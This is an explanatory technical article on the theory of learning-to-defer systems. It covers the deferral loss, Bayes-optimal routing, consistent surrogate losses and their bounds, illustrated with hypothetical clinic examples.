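# Theoretical guarantees for learning-to-defer systems that route cases to human experts

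## How a system decides between its own answer and an expert's

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for building systems that share work with an expert. For example, a program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays might report on most images itself and pass the rest to a radiologist. Its developers train one part to read images and another to choose which ones to hand over. That choice has to account for how good the radiologist is. Older methods ignore the expert's skill and let a program decline to answer when it is unsure.

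Some organisations already split work between software and people. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives the example of content moderation, where an algorithm catches the easy posts and people screen the rest. Breast screening may come to be divided in a similar way. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a study from March 2026 in which software removed about two thirds of mammograms from radiologists' workload as low-risk. The cancer detection rate rose by 15%, and the recall rate rose by nearly as much.

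Researchers have proved many results about learning-to-defer systems, most of which concern averages over many cases. How informative these averages are about a single patient depends on exactly what the system optimises, so this section begins with definitions.

### The parts and the loss

Each case has an input x, such as an image or a row of patient data, and a correct label y. The classifier, h, predicts a label from x. The rejector, r, outputs 0 if the classifier should answer and 1 if the case should go to the expert, whose answer is m. The rejector must decide before the expert sees the case, so it uses only x. The system's coverage is the share of cases that the classifier answers.

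The label y and the expert's prediction m are easy to confuse because both may come from people. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of X-rays, where y could be the consensus of three or more radiologists and m the reading of one radiologist who had no part in that consensus. Training requires both y and m for each case, which makes the data expensive.

The deferral loss is the average error of the whole system. When every mistake costs 1 and every right answer costs 0, Mozannar and Sontag's version is:

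L(h, r) = E[ (1 − r(x)) · 1{h(x) ≠ y} + r(x) · 1{m ≠ y} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over the distribution of cases. If the rejector keeps a case, only the classifier's mistake adds to the loss, and if it defers, only the expert's does. The classifier can therefore be wrong on every deferred case without increasing the loss, which is a reason to train the classifier and rejector together.

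Experts also cost money and time. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, write the consultation fee as a separate term:

L(h, r; c) = L(h, r) + c · P(r(x) = 1)

The fee c is in units of error, so c = 0.05 means twenty consultations are as bad as one mistake. Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, allow a more general penalty for deferral, α · 1{expert is wrong} + β, where β is the fee and α sets how much an expert's mistake counts relative to the machine's. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues instead ration the expert's time by capping the share of cases the system may defer.

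### The best possible rule

Suppose that someone knew all the probabilities. If the system keeps a case with input x, the best it can do is name the most likely class, and it will then be wrong with probability 1 minus the probability of that class. If it defers, it will be wrong with probability 1 − P(m = y | x). The deferral loss is an average of such terms, and a choice at one input places no limit on the choice at another, so picking the smaller term at every x minimises the whole. The result is the Bayes-optimal rule:

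- h(x) is the class y with the highest P(y | x).
- r(x) = 1, that is, defer, when P(m = y | x) ≥ the highest P(y | x). Otherwise keep the case.

If consulting the expert carries a fee c, the system should defer when the expert's chance of being right exceeds the classifier's by at least c. Soen and colleagues state this rule for a classifier that is already trained, as is usually the case when a hospital buys one. The system defers on a case x when doing so reduces the expected loss by at least c. The expert is therefore compared with that classifier's accuracy at x, which may be well below the best possible.

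The same comparison of gain and fee applies in more complex settings. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the system predicts numbers instead of classes, and asking an expert is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the expert's fee. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers systems that can also buy advice for the expert, such as an extra source of information. A source is worth buying exactly when it reduces the expert's expected loss by more than its fee, and the right advice can make an expert who would be a poor choice alone the best one.

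### An example with three types of case

A hypothetical clinic sees three types of cases. The only useful information in the input x is the case's type, and the classifier is the best possible given x.

| Case type | Share of cases | Classifier is right | Expert is right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 95% | 90% | Keep |
| B | 30% | 70% | 85% | Defer |
| C | 10% | 60% | 50% | Keep |

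The classifier alone is right on 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 84% of cases. The same sum for the expert gives 84.5%. The Bayes-optimal rule does better than either by deferring B and keeping A and C, which gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 88.5% of cases right. Its deferral loss is 11.5% and its coverage is 70%.

All of the improvement over the classifier comes from type B, where the expert is 15 percentage points better, so deferral reduces the total loss only when the fee is below 0.15. At a fee of 0.05, the total loss is 0.115 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.13, compared with 0.16 for a classifier that never defers.

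The classifier's confidence is lowest on type C cases, but the best rule still leaves them to the classifier because the expert is even less accurate on them. If the clinic deferred only the cases with the lowest confidence, it would send type C to the expert and keep the rest, and its accuracy would be 83%, which is lower than if it never asked the expert.

### Why being unsure is a poor reason to defer

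Deferring whenever the machine is unsure is the older idea, and it is the best policy when every rejected case carries the same penalty c, whatever happens to it afterwards. This policy is called Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who studied the trade-off between errors and rejections in 1957 and 1970. It involves no expert, and the system answers only when the most likely class has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the two-class case with c = 0.2. The system answers "positive" if the probability of a positive is above 0.8, "negative" if it is below 0.2, and rejects everything in between.

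In the clinic, the best routing sends B to the expert and leaves C to the classifier. No value of c makes Chow's rule do this, because the rule ranks cases by the classifier's confidence, so any threshold that rejects B, at 70%, also rejects C, at 60%. The rule does best when it sends both to the expert, which gives 87.5% accuracy.

Routing by confidence alone is still in use. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set two thresholds on the classifier's score and send everything between them to a human reviewer, whom they assume to be perfect. They show that, to maximize overall accuracy with a fixed number of reviews, the reviewer should get the cases whose probability is nearest to 0.5. This follows if the reviewer is perfect, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose the clinic's labels are yes or no and it can review one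 case in ten. The two-threshold policy would use every review on type C. A perfect reviewer would raise accuracy from 84% to 88%, while the expert in the table would lower it to 83%. Sending that expert a third of the type B cases instead would take the same number of reviews and raise accuracy to 85.5%.

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) extended learning to reject into learning to defer, which they also named. Their model either predicts or passes the case to a decision-maker outside the developers' control. They replaced Chow's constant penalty with the decision-maker's own loss on the case. They also proved that learning to reject is a special case of learning to defer. If the decision-maker has the same loss α on every case, the two training objectives become identical once the penalty shifts by α. In their example, a skin-cancer model does badly on melanomas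 without pigment, so Chow's rule would have it pass on them. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the model should answer despite its low confidence, just as the clinic's classifier should keep type C.

Madras and colleagues had trouble getting records of real decisions, so they simulated the decision-maker with a second neural network that saw extra information. They used two real datasets, one on whether criminal defendants reoffend and one on patients' health. To imitate an inconsistent human, they flipped this network's answers 30% of the time for one subgroup, younger people in the first dataset and men in the second. Compared with rejection models, models that learned to defer sent the decision-maker more cases from the reliable subgroup and fewer from the unreliable one. On the defendants' data, the best of them beat both the classifier and the simulated decision-maker working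 alone, even though the decision-maker was less accurate overall than the classifier. This is good evidence that the idea works when a column in the data identifies the cases where an expert is unreliable, though a real expert's weak spots may be harder to find.

In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) used doctors' gradings of retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease. The doctors' error rate was roughly 5.5% and the algorithm's was 4%, and splitting the images between them reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on about 40% of the images, but its error rate on a small set was far above its average. Part of the improvement came from letting doctors put more effort into the hard images when they no longer had to grade the easy ones, which Raghu and colleagues represented by using several doctors' gradings of the same image.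 The deferral loss above uses one expert answer per case, so the 3.5% does not measure it directly.

### What the expert knows and the system does not

On type B cases, the classifier is the best possible given x, yet the expert still beats it by 15 points. An expert who had only x could not do that, because no guess based on x alone can beat choosing the most likely class. So the expert must know something about B cases that x does not contain. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) note more generally in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that an expert with knowledge the classifier lacks can outperform even the Bayes-optimal classifier. Deferral can also help in practice because most classifiers fall short of the best possible one, for lack of data or capacity.

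Doctors in at least one emergency service have extra knowledge of this kind. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients who arrived at three hospitals with acute bleeding in the gut. Guidelines recommend a risk score for such patients based on nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. Alur and colleagues paired patients who were identical on all nine and calculated how the number of errors would change if the doctors' decisions to admit or discharge were swapped within each pair. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, a swap would have been as likely to remove an error as to add one. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps would have added errors and 2 would have removed them.

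The doctors were still less accurate overall than the score. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 was right for 60% of patients, against 55% for the doctors, and caught nearly as many of the patients who needed care (98% against 99%). An expert can therefore be less accurate overall and still know something useful. The score uses only nine facts, and a model with the full medical record might recover some of what the doctors knew, but not all of it. Alur and colleagues give the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and may not be in the record, but which a doctor can ask about.

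The rejector has access only to x, while the expert may have other information. The quantity P(m = y | x) is an average over everything the expert might find out. Suppose that in the clinic one C patient in five has a revealing history, and that the expert is right on 90% of those patients and 40% of the other C patients. The average is still 50%, so the rule keeps every C case, including those the expert would probably get right. "Bayes-optimal" means the best that anyone can do from x, which can be worse for a particular patient than the best available decision.

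### How guarantees differ

Nobody knows the probabilities that the Bayes-optimal rule requires. Developers have only a finite set of past cases, and minimising the deferral loss directly is too hard for most models, so they train on a smoother substitute called a surrogate loss. The clinic's real system will therefore probably fall short of 88.5%. The guarantees in this field bound shortfalls like this one, or particular kinds of failure, and they differ in what they cover and assume.

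Most guarantees for learning-to-defer systems are about averages. An expert who is right on 85% of type B cases could still fail on every type B patient with some rare condition. A per-input guarantee would rule out such failures for every input in a specified set. Formal verification, which mathematically proves properties of a trained network, can provide per-input guarantees, though for narrower properties than whether the right party handled a case.

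The theorems also differ in how much data they assume. Some describe what happens with unlimited data and perfect training. The clinic, however, might have only 40 past B cases, with the expert right on 34 and the classifier on 28. Those rates match the table exactly, but the usual 95% margins of error would be about 11 and 14 percentage points. The ranges overlap, and the clinic could not be sure from each party's record alone that B is worth deferring.

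The main result in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the distribution of cases in use stays fixed and that the experts' behavior does not change. It also does not guarantee that training a finite network will reach the minimum described in the theorem. Mou and colleagues let the expert's chance of being right vary with time, as a radiologist's might over a long shift. The best classifier stays the same, but the best rejector now depends on the time as well as on x. In the clinic, B cases should go back to the classifier at any hour when the expert's accuracy on them falls below 70%.

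## Proofs that a training loss leads to the best deferral rule

It is hard to approach the Bayes-optimal rule by searching for the classifier and rejector with the lowest deferral loss on past cases, because that loss only counts mistakes. Neural networks train by small adjustments to their parameters, each in a direction that lowers the loss, and a small adjustment to a rejector usually moves no case between the classifier and the expert. The count of mistakes then stays the same, so the training procedure has no direction to follow. When a case does move, the loss can jump. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* that the problem is NP-hard even in simple settings, so no known algorithm solves every instance quickly.

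A surrogate loss avoids these jumps because it changes smoothly with the model's outputs. A low surrogate loss is useful only if it leads to a low deferral loss, which Bayes consistency guarantees in the limit. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* defines a surrogate as Bayes consistent if, for every sequence of models whose surrogate loss, averaged over the whole distribution of cases, approaches the lowest value any function could reach, the deferral loss also approaches its lowest possible value. For the clinic in the previous section, the error rate would approach 11.5%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, require this to hold for every distribution of cases.

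### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag gave the first surrogate loss with a proof of Bayes consistency for any number of classes. Their model has one score for each of the K classes, g_1 to g_K, and one more for deferral, g_d. If g_d is the highest score, the system defers. Otherwise, it predicts the class with the highest score. A single network therefore serves as both the classifier and the rejector, and developers need only add one output to an existing model.

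The softmax function turns the scores into positive outputs that add up to 1. It divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials:

q_i = exp(g_i) / [exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K) + exp(g_d)]

The deferral output, written p below, has exp(g_d) on top and the same denominator.

An ordinary classification loss cannot train this model directly, because a case can have two right answers. If the expert is correct, then both naming the true label and deferring avoid a mistake. Mozannar and Sontag dealt with this by moving to cost-sensitive learning, in which every action has its own cost on every case. Their general loss is:

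L = − Σ (highest cost − cost of action i) · log(output for action i)

The sum runs over all K + 1 actions. The bracketed term is how much action i saves compared with the worst available action, so the loss falls fastest when the model raises the outputs of the actions that save the most.

In the deferral problem, naming label i costs 1 if i is wrong and 0 if it is right. Deferring costs 1 if the expert is wrong and 0 otherwise. At least one label is always wrong, so the highest cost is 1. The true label then saves 1, every other label saves 0, and deferral saves 1 only when the expert is right. Most of the sum disappears, which leaves the Mozannar–Sontag loss:

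L(g; x, y, m) = − log q_y − 1{m = y} · log p

On a case the expert got wrong, this is the usual cross-entropy loss for training a classifier. If the expert got the case right, the two terms cannot both be small, because q_y and p cannot both be close to 1, and the loss is lowest when each is 1/2.

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is also never smaller than the number of mistakes. If the system makes a mistake, some action other than naming the true label has an output at least as large as q_y. The two outputs add up to at most 1, so q_y is at most 1/2 and the first term is at least 1. A low surrogate loss therefore guarantees a low deferral loss, but this guarantee is weak because even the best possible model has a surrogate loss well above zero whenever labels are uncertain or the expert is often right. Proving consistency requires examining where the surrogate loss reaches its minimum.

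### Where the minimum lies

Fix an input x. Let η_i be the probability that the label is i given x, and let a be the probability that the expert is right given x. The average loss over everything that could happen at this input is:

− Σ η_i · log q_i − a · log p

The expert's term has weight a because it counts only when the expert is right. If the scores can be any function of x, minimising the expected loss at each x separately minimises the total, as it does for the deferral loss.

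The class probabilities add up to 1, so the weights in this expression add up to 1 + a. Dividing each weight by 1 + a gives a proper probability distribution, t. The average loss is then (1 + a) times the cross-entropy between t and the model's outputs, a step that *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* uses to shorten the proof. Cross-entropy equals a constant plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The minimum is therefore at:

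q_i = η_i / (1 + a) and p = a / (1 + a)

Mozannar and Sontag found the same point by setting derivatives to zero. Every output has the same denominator, so the division does not change their order. The highest class output belongs to the most likely class, and the deferral output is the largest exactly when a is at least as high as the largest η_i, as in the Bayes-optimal rule.

Type B cases in the clinic show the arithmetic. Suppose that these patients have one of three conditions, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and recall that the expert is right 85% of the time. Dividing by 1.85 gives class outputs of about 0.378, 0.108 and 0.054, and a deferral output of 0.459. The system defers. The same calculation for all three types gives:

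| Case type | Most likely class | Expert is right | Highest class output | Deferral output | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 0.500 | 0.474 | Keep |
| B | 70% | 85% | 0.378 | 0.459 | Defer |
| C | 60% | 50% | 0.400 | 0.333 | Keep |

The deferral output is higher for type A than for type B, but the system keeps A and defers B. Someone who sent a busy expert only the few cases with the highest deferral outputs would therefore pick the wrong ones.

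The general cost-sensitive loss has the same kind of minimum. Each action's output is its share of the total expected savings, so the action with the lowest expected cost has the largest output. This lets developers include a consultation fee. With a fee of 0.2, deferring a type B case costs 0.15 + 0.2 = 0.35 on average, compared with 0.30 for the classifier's best guess. At the minimum, the highest class output is about 0.412 and the deferral output is about 0.384, so the system does not defer the case.

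The proof depends on the exact weights in the loss. Mozannar and Sontag also tried multiplying the classifier's term by a number w whenever the expert is right. A value below 1 shifts training toward cases that the expert gets wrong. They treated w as a setting to tune, but any value other than 1 breaks consistency. Suppose that the most likely class has probability 0.9, the expert is right 70% of the time whatever the true label, and w = 0.5. The weight on the most likely class falls to 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3) = 0.585, while the weight on deferral stays at 0.7. Because deferral has the larger weight, the system would defer to an expert who is wrong three times as often as the classifier.

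### An earlier loss that fails the test

Madras and colleagues trained their systems with a different kind of loss. It treats the classifier and the human as two experts in a mixture, with the rejector setting the share of each. Mozannar and Sontag extended it to many classes and examined its minimum. If ρ is the rejector's probability of deferring and the outputs q_i now cover only the classes, their version is:

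L_mix = (1 − ρ) · (− log q_y) + ρ · 1{m ≠ y}

This loss counts the human's mistakes but uses a logarithm for the classifier, so it measures the two on different scales, even though it resembles a smooth version of the deferral loss.

At a fixed input, the best class outputs are the true probabilities η_i, whatever the value of ρ. The classifier's part of the loss then equals the entropy of those probabilities, H = − Σ η_i log η_i, which measures how spread out they are. The total loss is (1 − ρ) · H + ρ · (1 − a), which is linear in ρ, so its minimum is at ρ = 0 or ρ = 1. The system therefore defers whenever H is at least as large as the expert's error rate, 1 − a, whereas the best rule compares the expert's error rate with the classifier's error rate.

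With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the classifier is wrong 30% of the time, but the entropy, computed with natural logarithms, is about 0.80, so the system would defer even to an expert who was wrong on 75% of such cases. Entropy computed this way is never smaller than the classifier's error rate, so with perfect training the only error this loss can cause is deferring too often. In the clinic, the system would send every case to the expert. This includes type A, where the classifier is right 95% of the time, because the entropy is at least 0.198 and the expert's error rate is only 0.10. The clinic would get 84.5% of cases right instead of 88.5%, and more data would not help.

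Mozannar and Sontag saw the opposite failure when they trained a close variant of this loss to sort photographs into ten classes. With simulated experts who knew seven or fewer of the classes, the system almost never deferred. As the network memorised its training images, its loss on them fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same, so the classifier came to look better than any expert. Replacing the logarithm in L_mix with a count of the classifier's mistakes would restore consistency, but the loss would no longer be smooth. The mixture loss does have the advantage of realizable consistency, which matters for models of limited capacity.

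### Reading the expert's accuracy from the model

A hospital may want more from the system than a decision. If the system defers, staff may want to know how likely the expert is to be right, and a manager who changes the consultation fee needs to know how much the expert adds. The Mozannar–Sontag loss provides this estimate indirectly. At the minimum p = a / (1 + a), and solving for a gives:

a = p / (1 − p)

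For type B, 0.459 / 0.541 recovers the expert's accuracy of 85%. The deferral output alone, 46%, is far too low. Differences between raw outputs are also too small. The gap between 0.459 and 0.378 is about 0.08, while the expert's real advantage is 0.15, so subtracting a new fee of 0.10 from the raw gap would make the system keep a case it should defer.

The formula works only if p is at most 1/2. This always holds at the exact minimum, because a cannot exceed 1, but softmax allows p to be anything between 0 and 1. If imperfect training gives p = 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 0.6 / 0.4, or 150%. Verma and Nalisnick checked how often this happens using a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five of ten image classes and much less often on the others. The estimate exceeded 100% for 3,940 of 10,000 test images.

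Verma and Nalisnick also give an extreme example in which two classes are equally likely and the expert is always right. The ideal outputs are 1/4 for each class and 1/2 for deferral, although a reader would probably expect a deferral output near 1, since the classifier is useless and the expert is perfect. A network that produced 0.98 for deferral would make the right decision, but its estimate of the expert's accuracy would be 4,900%.

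Rounding such estimates down to 100% gives valid probabilities, but they are still inaccurate, because the system would then report certainty about an expert who might be right only 75% of the time. Estimates below 100% are also sensitive to small errors in p. An output of 0.45 implies an accuracy of 82% and an output of 0.49 implies 96%, so an error in p becomes more than three times as large in the estimate.

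None of this contradicts the consistency theorem, which concerns the order of the outputs at the minimum of the training loss. A model can get that order right while its numbers are wrong, so a proof about a system's decisions does not guarantee that the probabilities displayed beside them are accurate.

### One yes-or-no question for each output

Verma and Nalisnick's remedy is to drop the softmax and train each output as a separate yes-or-no prediction. Each class output estimates whether the label is that class, and the deferral output estimates whether the expert is right. Their one-versus-all loss is:

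L = φ(g_y) + Σ φ(−g_i) + 1{m = y} · φ(g_d) + 1{m ≠ y} · φ(−g_d)

The sum covers every class i other than y. The usual choice for φ is the logistic loss, φ(z) = log(1 + exp(−z)), which is small when z is large and positive. The loss therefore falls as the true label's score rises and the other labels' scores drop. It also falls as the deferral score rises on cases the expert got right, or as that score drops on cases the expert got wrong.

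With the logistic loss φ, the average loss for the deferral score at a fixed x is a · φ(g_d) + (1 − a) · φ(−g_d). It is lowest when the sigmoid of g_d, 1 / (1 + exp(−g_d)), equals a. By the same argument, the sigmoid of each class score equals η_i at the minimum. Sigmoids always lie between 0 and 1, and for type B the four outputs are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.85, with no conversion needed. The sigmoid increases with the score, so choosing the highest score again gives the Bayes-optimal rule.

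Verma and Nalisnick proved consistency for a broader family of functions φ whose minima give the underlying probability. They first show that, at any single input, bringing the surrogate close enough to its minimum also brings the decision close to the best one. They then extend this to the whole distribution by assuming that the model can represent any measurable function, which in practice means any function.

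An output of 0.6 now means an estimated accuracy of 60%, which may be wrong but is at least possible. However, the class outputs need not add up to 1 before training reaches the minimum. A model might give three mutually exclusive diagnoses probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Verma and Nalisnick accept this and use only the highest class output to measure the classifier's confidence.

### A softmax that treats deferral differently

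Cao and colleagues proved that symmetry causes the problem, although the one-versus-all loss might suggest that softmax does. They considered a general recipe from earlier work by Charusaie and colleagues, which takes any consistent loss for ordinary classification and applies it once to the true label and, if the expert is right, again to deferral. Every loss built this way is consistent for deferral, and using cross-entropy gives the Mozannar–Sontag loss.

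Most ordinary classification losses are symmetric, meaning that swapping two class names changes nothing. Cao and colleagues showed that a symmetric loss in this recipe always leads to an estimate of the expert's accuracy that has no upper limit, or to a modified version of such an estimate, such as one capped at 100%. An ordinary one-versus-all loss has the same flaw when used in the recipe, since its best outputs are again η_i / (1 + a) and a / (1 + a). Verma and Nalisnick's loss avoids the problem because it treats the deferral score differently from the class scores.

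The quantities to estimate are themselves asymmetric. The class probabilities must add up to 1, while the expert's accuracy can be anything from 0 to 1 regardless of the others. Cao and colleagues designed an asymmetric softmax to match. For the classes, it is a normal softmax that leaves out the deferral score:

q_i = exp(g_i) / [exp(g_1) + … + exp(g_K)]

For deferral, the denominator includes every score except the highest class score:

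u = exp(g_d) / [exp(g_d) + R]

Here R is the sum of the exponentials of all the class scores apart from the highest. The value u is the estimate of the expert's accuracy, and it can never exceed 1 because its denominator contains its numerator. The loss combines cross-entropy for the label with a yes-or-no loss for the expert:

L = − log q_y − 1{m = y} · log u − 1{m ≠ y} · log(1 − u)

Leaving out the highest class score keeps the decision rule simple. If g_max is that score, the highest class output is exp(g_max) / [exp(g_max) + R], which is u with g_max in place of g_d. The larger score therefore gives the larger probability, so comparing g_max with g_d is the same as comparing the classifier's confidence with the expert's estimated accuracy.

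For type B, one set of scores that reaches the minimum has class exponentials of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. R is then 0.3, and the deferral exponential must be 1.7, because 1.7 / (1.7 + 0.3) = 0.85. The system defers because 1.7 is greater than 0.7.

Cao and colleagues proved that this loss is Bayes consistent and that its outputs at the minimum equal the true class probabilities and the expert's true accuracy. Unlike the one-versus-all loss, it also keeps the sum of the class outputs at 1 throughout training. However, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* shows that the two tasks are still linked. Because u depends on the class scores through R, an error in estimating the expert's accuracy also changes the class scores during training. This effect averages to zero at the minimum, but on a single case it can grow in proportion to the number of experts.

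### How close is close enough

Bayes consistency describes a limit, and no real training run reaches one. A consistency bound is more informative because it converts a given shortfall in the surrogate loss into a largest possible shortfall in the deferral loss. For the asymmetric softmax, Cao and colleagues proved that:

excess deferral loss ≤ √(2 × excess surrogate loss)

"Excess" means the amount above the lowest value that any function could reach. At any input, the excess surrogate loss is the KL divergence between the true and estimated class probabilities, plus the same divergence for the expert's accuracy. Pinsker's inequality then implies that no estimated probability is off by more than √(excess / 2). The system chooses the action with the highest estimated chance of being right. If that action is not the best one, its true chance of being right falls short of the best action's by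 at most two such errors, one for each action, which total √(2 × excess). The bound still holds after averaging over inputs because the square root is concave.

Because of the square root, the bound gives a useful guarantee only when the surrogate loss is very close to its minimum. To guarantee that the clinic's error rate is within 2 percentage points of 11.5%, the surrogate loss would have to be within 0.0002 of its minimum. A loss 0.02 above the minimum guarantees only that the error rate is within 20 points. The bound also limits only the average over all cases. An error rate 2 points too high could come from slightly poor choices everywhere, or from 5% of cases in which the system picks a party who is 40 points less likely to be right.

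Cao and colleagues' theorem places the same limit on the classifier's excess error over all cases, including those that the system defers. A low deferral loss does not guarantee this, because it ignores the classifier's mistakes on deferred cases. The limit would matter to a clinic where the classifier must decide those cases when the expert is away.

The Mozannar–Sontag loss has a similar bound, but with one expert the constant in front of the square root is 2 instead of √2. The two surrogate losses have different scales, and one may be easier to minimise than the other, so the larger constant does not make the Mozannar–Sontag loss worse by a fixed amount.

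### Several experts

A loss can also remain consistent after changes that make training harder. The natural extension of the Mozannar–Sontag loss to several experts adds one deferral output and one logarithm for each expert. The best outputs are the class probabilities and the experts' accuracies, all divided by 1 plus the sum of the accuracies. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates* gives an example with two classes, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and an expert who is right 90% of the time. The best outputs are 0.316 and 0.211 for the classes and 0.474 for the expert. Adding three copies of the expert does not change the decision, but it shrinks the class outputs to 0.130 and 0.087 and each expert's output to 0.196.

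The order is still correct, so the theorem still holds, but the copies change how training proceeds. A case that all four experts get right contributes five terms to the loss instead of two, so it has two and a half times as much influence on the model, although the extra experts add no information.

The paper's alternative uses an ordinary softmax for the classes and a separate sigmoid for each expert, none of which share scores. Minimizing the loss recovers the true class probabilities and each expert's true accuracy, and duplicating an expert does not change the target for any other output. If each expert's term has a weight of at least 1, the constant in front of the square root in the bound is √2 for any number of experts, the same as for the asymmetric softmax. If developers fix the total weight across experts instead, the constant eventually grows with the square root of the number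 of experts.

### What the theorems assume

All these proofs minimise the loss separately at each input, which requires a model that can represent any function. Real models are more limited, so an adjustment that improves a model's outputs on type B may worsen them on type C. The system with the lowest achievable surrogate loss may then have a poor deferral loss. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) proves H-consistency bounds, which apply within a given hypothesis class and also imply Bayes consistency.

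The assumption of unlimited capacity also removes a main reason for training the classifier and rejector together. If the classifier can be any function, the best one is the same with or without an expert. Mozannar and Sontag note that a simpler method, which trains the classifier on its own and a second model to predict whether the expert will be right, is also consistent. It defers when the expert's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. Joint training helps when limited capacity forces the classifier to trade accuracy on some cases for accuracy on others, or when data are scarce.

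The theorems also treat the average loss over the true distribution as known. Developers have only a sample, which makes unlimited model capacity a problem. If no two past patients have identical records, a model that can represent any function can minimise the surrogate loss on those patients by memorising them. It would put all its output on the true label where the expert was wrong, and split its output equally between the true label and deferral where the expert was right. Fitting the past patients this way would not constrain the model's outputs for new ones.

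Even with unlimited data, training would have to find the minimum of the surrogate loss. The Mozannar–Sontag loss is convex in the scores, so every local minimum is a global minimum when the scores can vary freely. But a neural network's scores are nonlinear functions of its parameters, so the loss is generally not convex in those parameters. The consistency bounds also cover training that stops short of the minimum, but applying them requires knowing how far the surrogate loss is above its lowest achievable value. That value depends on the same unknown probabilities as the Bayes-optimal rule.

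Finally, the theorems assume that the expert does not change. If a new doctor is right on only 65% of type B cases, the clinic's system will still defer those cases because its trained outputs have not changed, even though the classifier would be right on 70% of them.

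## Proofs for models of limited capacity

Bayes consistency assumes unlimited capacity, but a clinic with records of only a few hundred patients would usually train a simple model. Mozannar and colleagues point out that linear models are also common on top of large networks, since developers often retrain only the last layer of a pretrained network. The Bayes-optimal rule may then lie outside the hypothesis class H, the set of functions the model can represent. In that case, Bayes consistency gives no guarantee about the member of H with the lowest surrogate loss.

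### Two groups of patients and a linear model

A simple classifier can be good enough if the rejector sends the right cases to the expert, because the classifier then needs to fit only the cases that the expert handles badly. Mozannar and colleagues describe a setting where the expert is perfect in one region of the input space and a straight line separates the two labels everywhere else. A linear rejector can send the cases in that region to the expert, and a linear classifier can label the rest without a mistake.

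In a second hypothetical clinic, 60% of patients are adults and 40% are children. A blood marker is high in half of each group and low in the other half. In children, a high marker means illness, but in adults a low one does. The expert is always right about adults and right about half of the children, regardless of the marker. The model has scores for "ill", "healthy" and deferral, and each is a weighted sum of the age group and the marker, plus a constant. No such classifier can be right about everyone without deferring, because it can only interpret the marker in the same direction for both groups. The system can still avoid all errors by deferring every adult and classifying children as ill if their marker is high and healthy if it is low.

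Minimising the Mozannar–Sontag loss from the previous section does not find this system. The loss is convex in the weights of a linear model, so its minimum can be calculated exactly:

| Patients | Output for the true diagnosis | Output for the wrong diagnosis | Deferral output | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | Defer, and the expert is right |
| Children | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 | Keep, and the classifier is wrong |

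The system misdiagnoses every child. It diagnoses 60% of patients correctly, while the expert alone would diagnose 80% correctly. This happens because the term − log q_y trains the classifier on every case, including those the system defers. Adults outnumber children, so the classifier learns to read the marker as if every patient were an adult. If children were the majority, the same loss would lead to the system with no errors.

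The one-versus-all loss fails in the same way, and so does training the classifier first and then a model of the expert. Both give each child's wrong diagnosis a probability of 60%, which is higher than the expert's 50%, so the system keeps the case. All three methods are Bayes consistent, but more data would not help any of them.

Mozannar and colleagues use a different example, with three labels and four regions, to prove that the Mozannar–Sontag loss fails. Two regions share a label, and the expert is right only in the larger of them. The model can use each of its scores in only one region, so it should defer the larger region and save the label's score for the smaller one. But the loss is lower if the model uses that score in the larger region, which it already defers.

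### A loss that accepts either right answer

A surrogate loss is realizable consistent for a class H if it passes the following test. Whenever H contains a system with zero deferral loss, minimising the surrogate within H must also give a system with zero deferral loss. Mozannar and colleagues propose a loss that passes:

L = − 2 log(q_y + 1{m = y} · p)

As before, q_y is the output for the true label and p is the deferral output. If the expert is wrong, only a high q_y makes the loss small. If the expert is right, the loss depends on q_y + p, so the model can put all its output on deferral without penalty.

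The proof has two steps. The first shows that, with logarithms to base 2, the loss is at least 1 whenever the system makes a mistake. If the expert is wrong, q_y is at most 1/2, as it was for the Mozannar–Sontag loss, so the loss is at least 2. If the expert is right, a mistake means a wrong label has the highest output. That output is no smaller than either q_y or p, so q_y + p is at most 2/3 and the loss is at least 1.17.

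Second, multiplying all the scores of the error-free system by a growing number leaves its decisions unchanged but moves the highest output on each case toward 1. That output is always for the true label or for deferring to an expert who is right, so the loss approaches zero. The lowest possible surrogate loss is therefore zero, and by the first step, a system that reaches it makes no mistakes.

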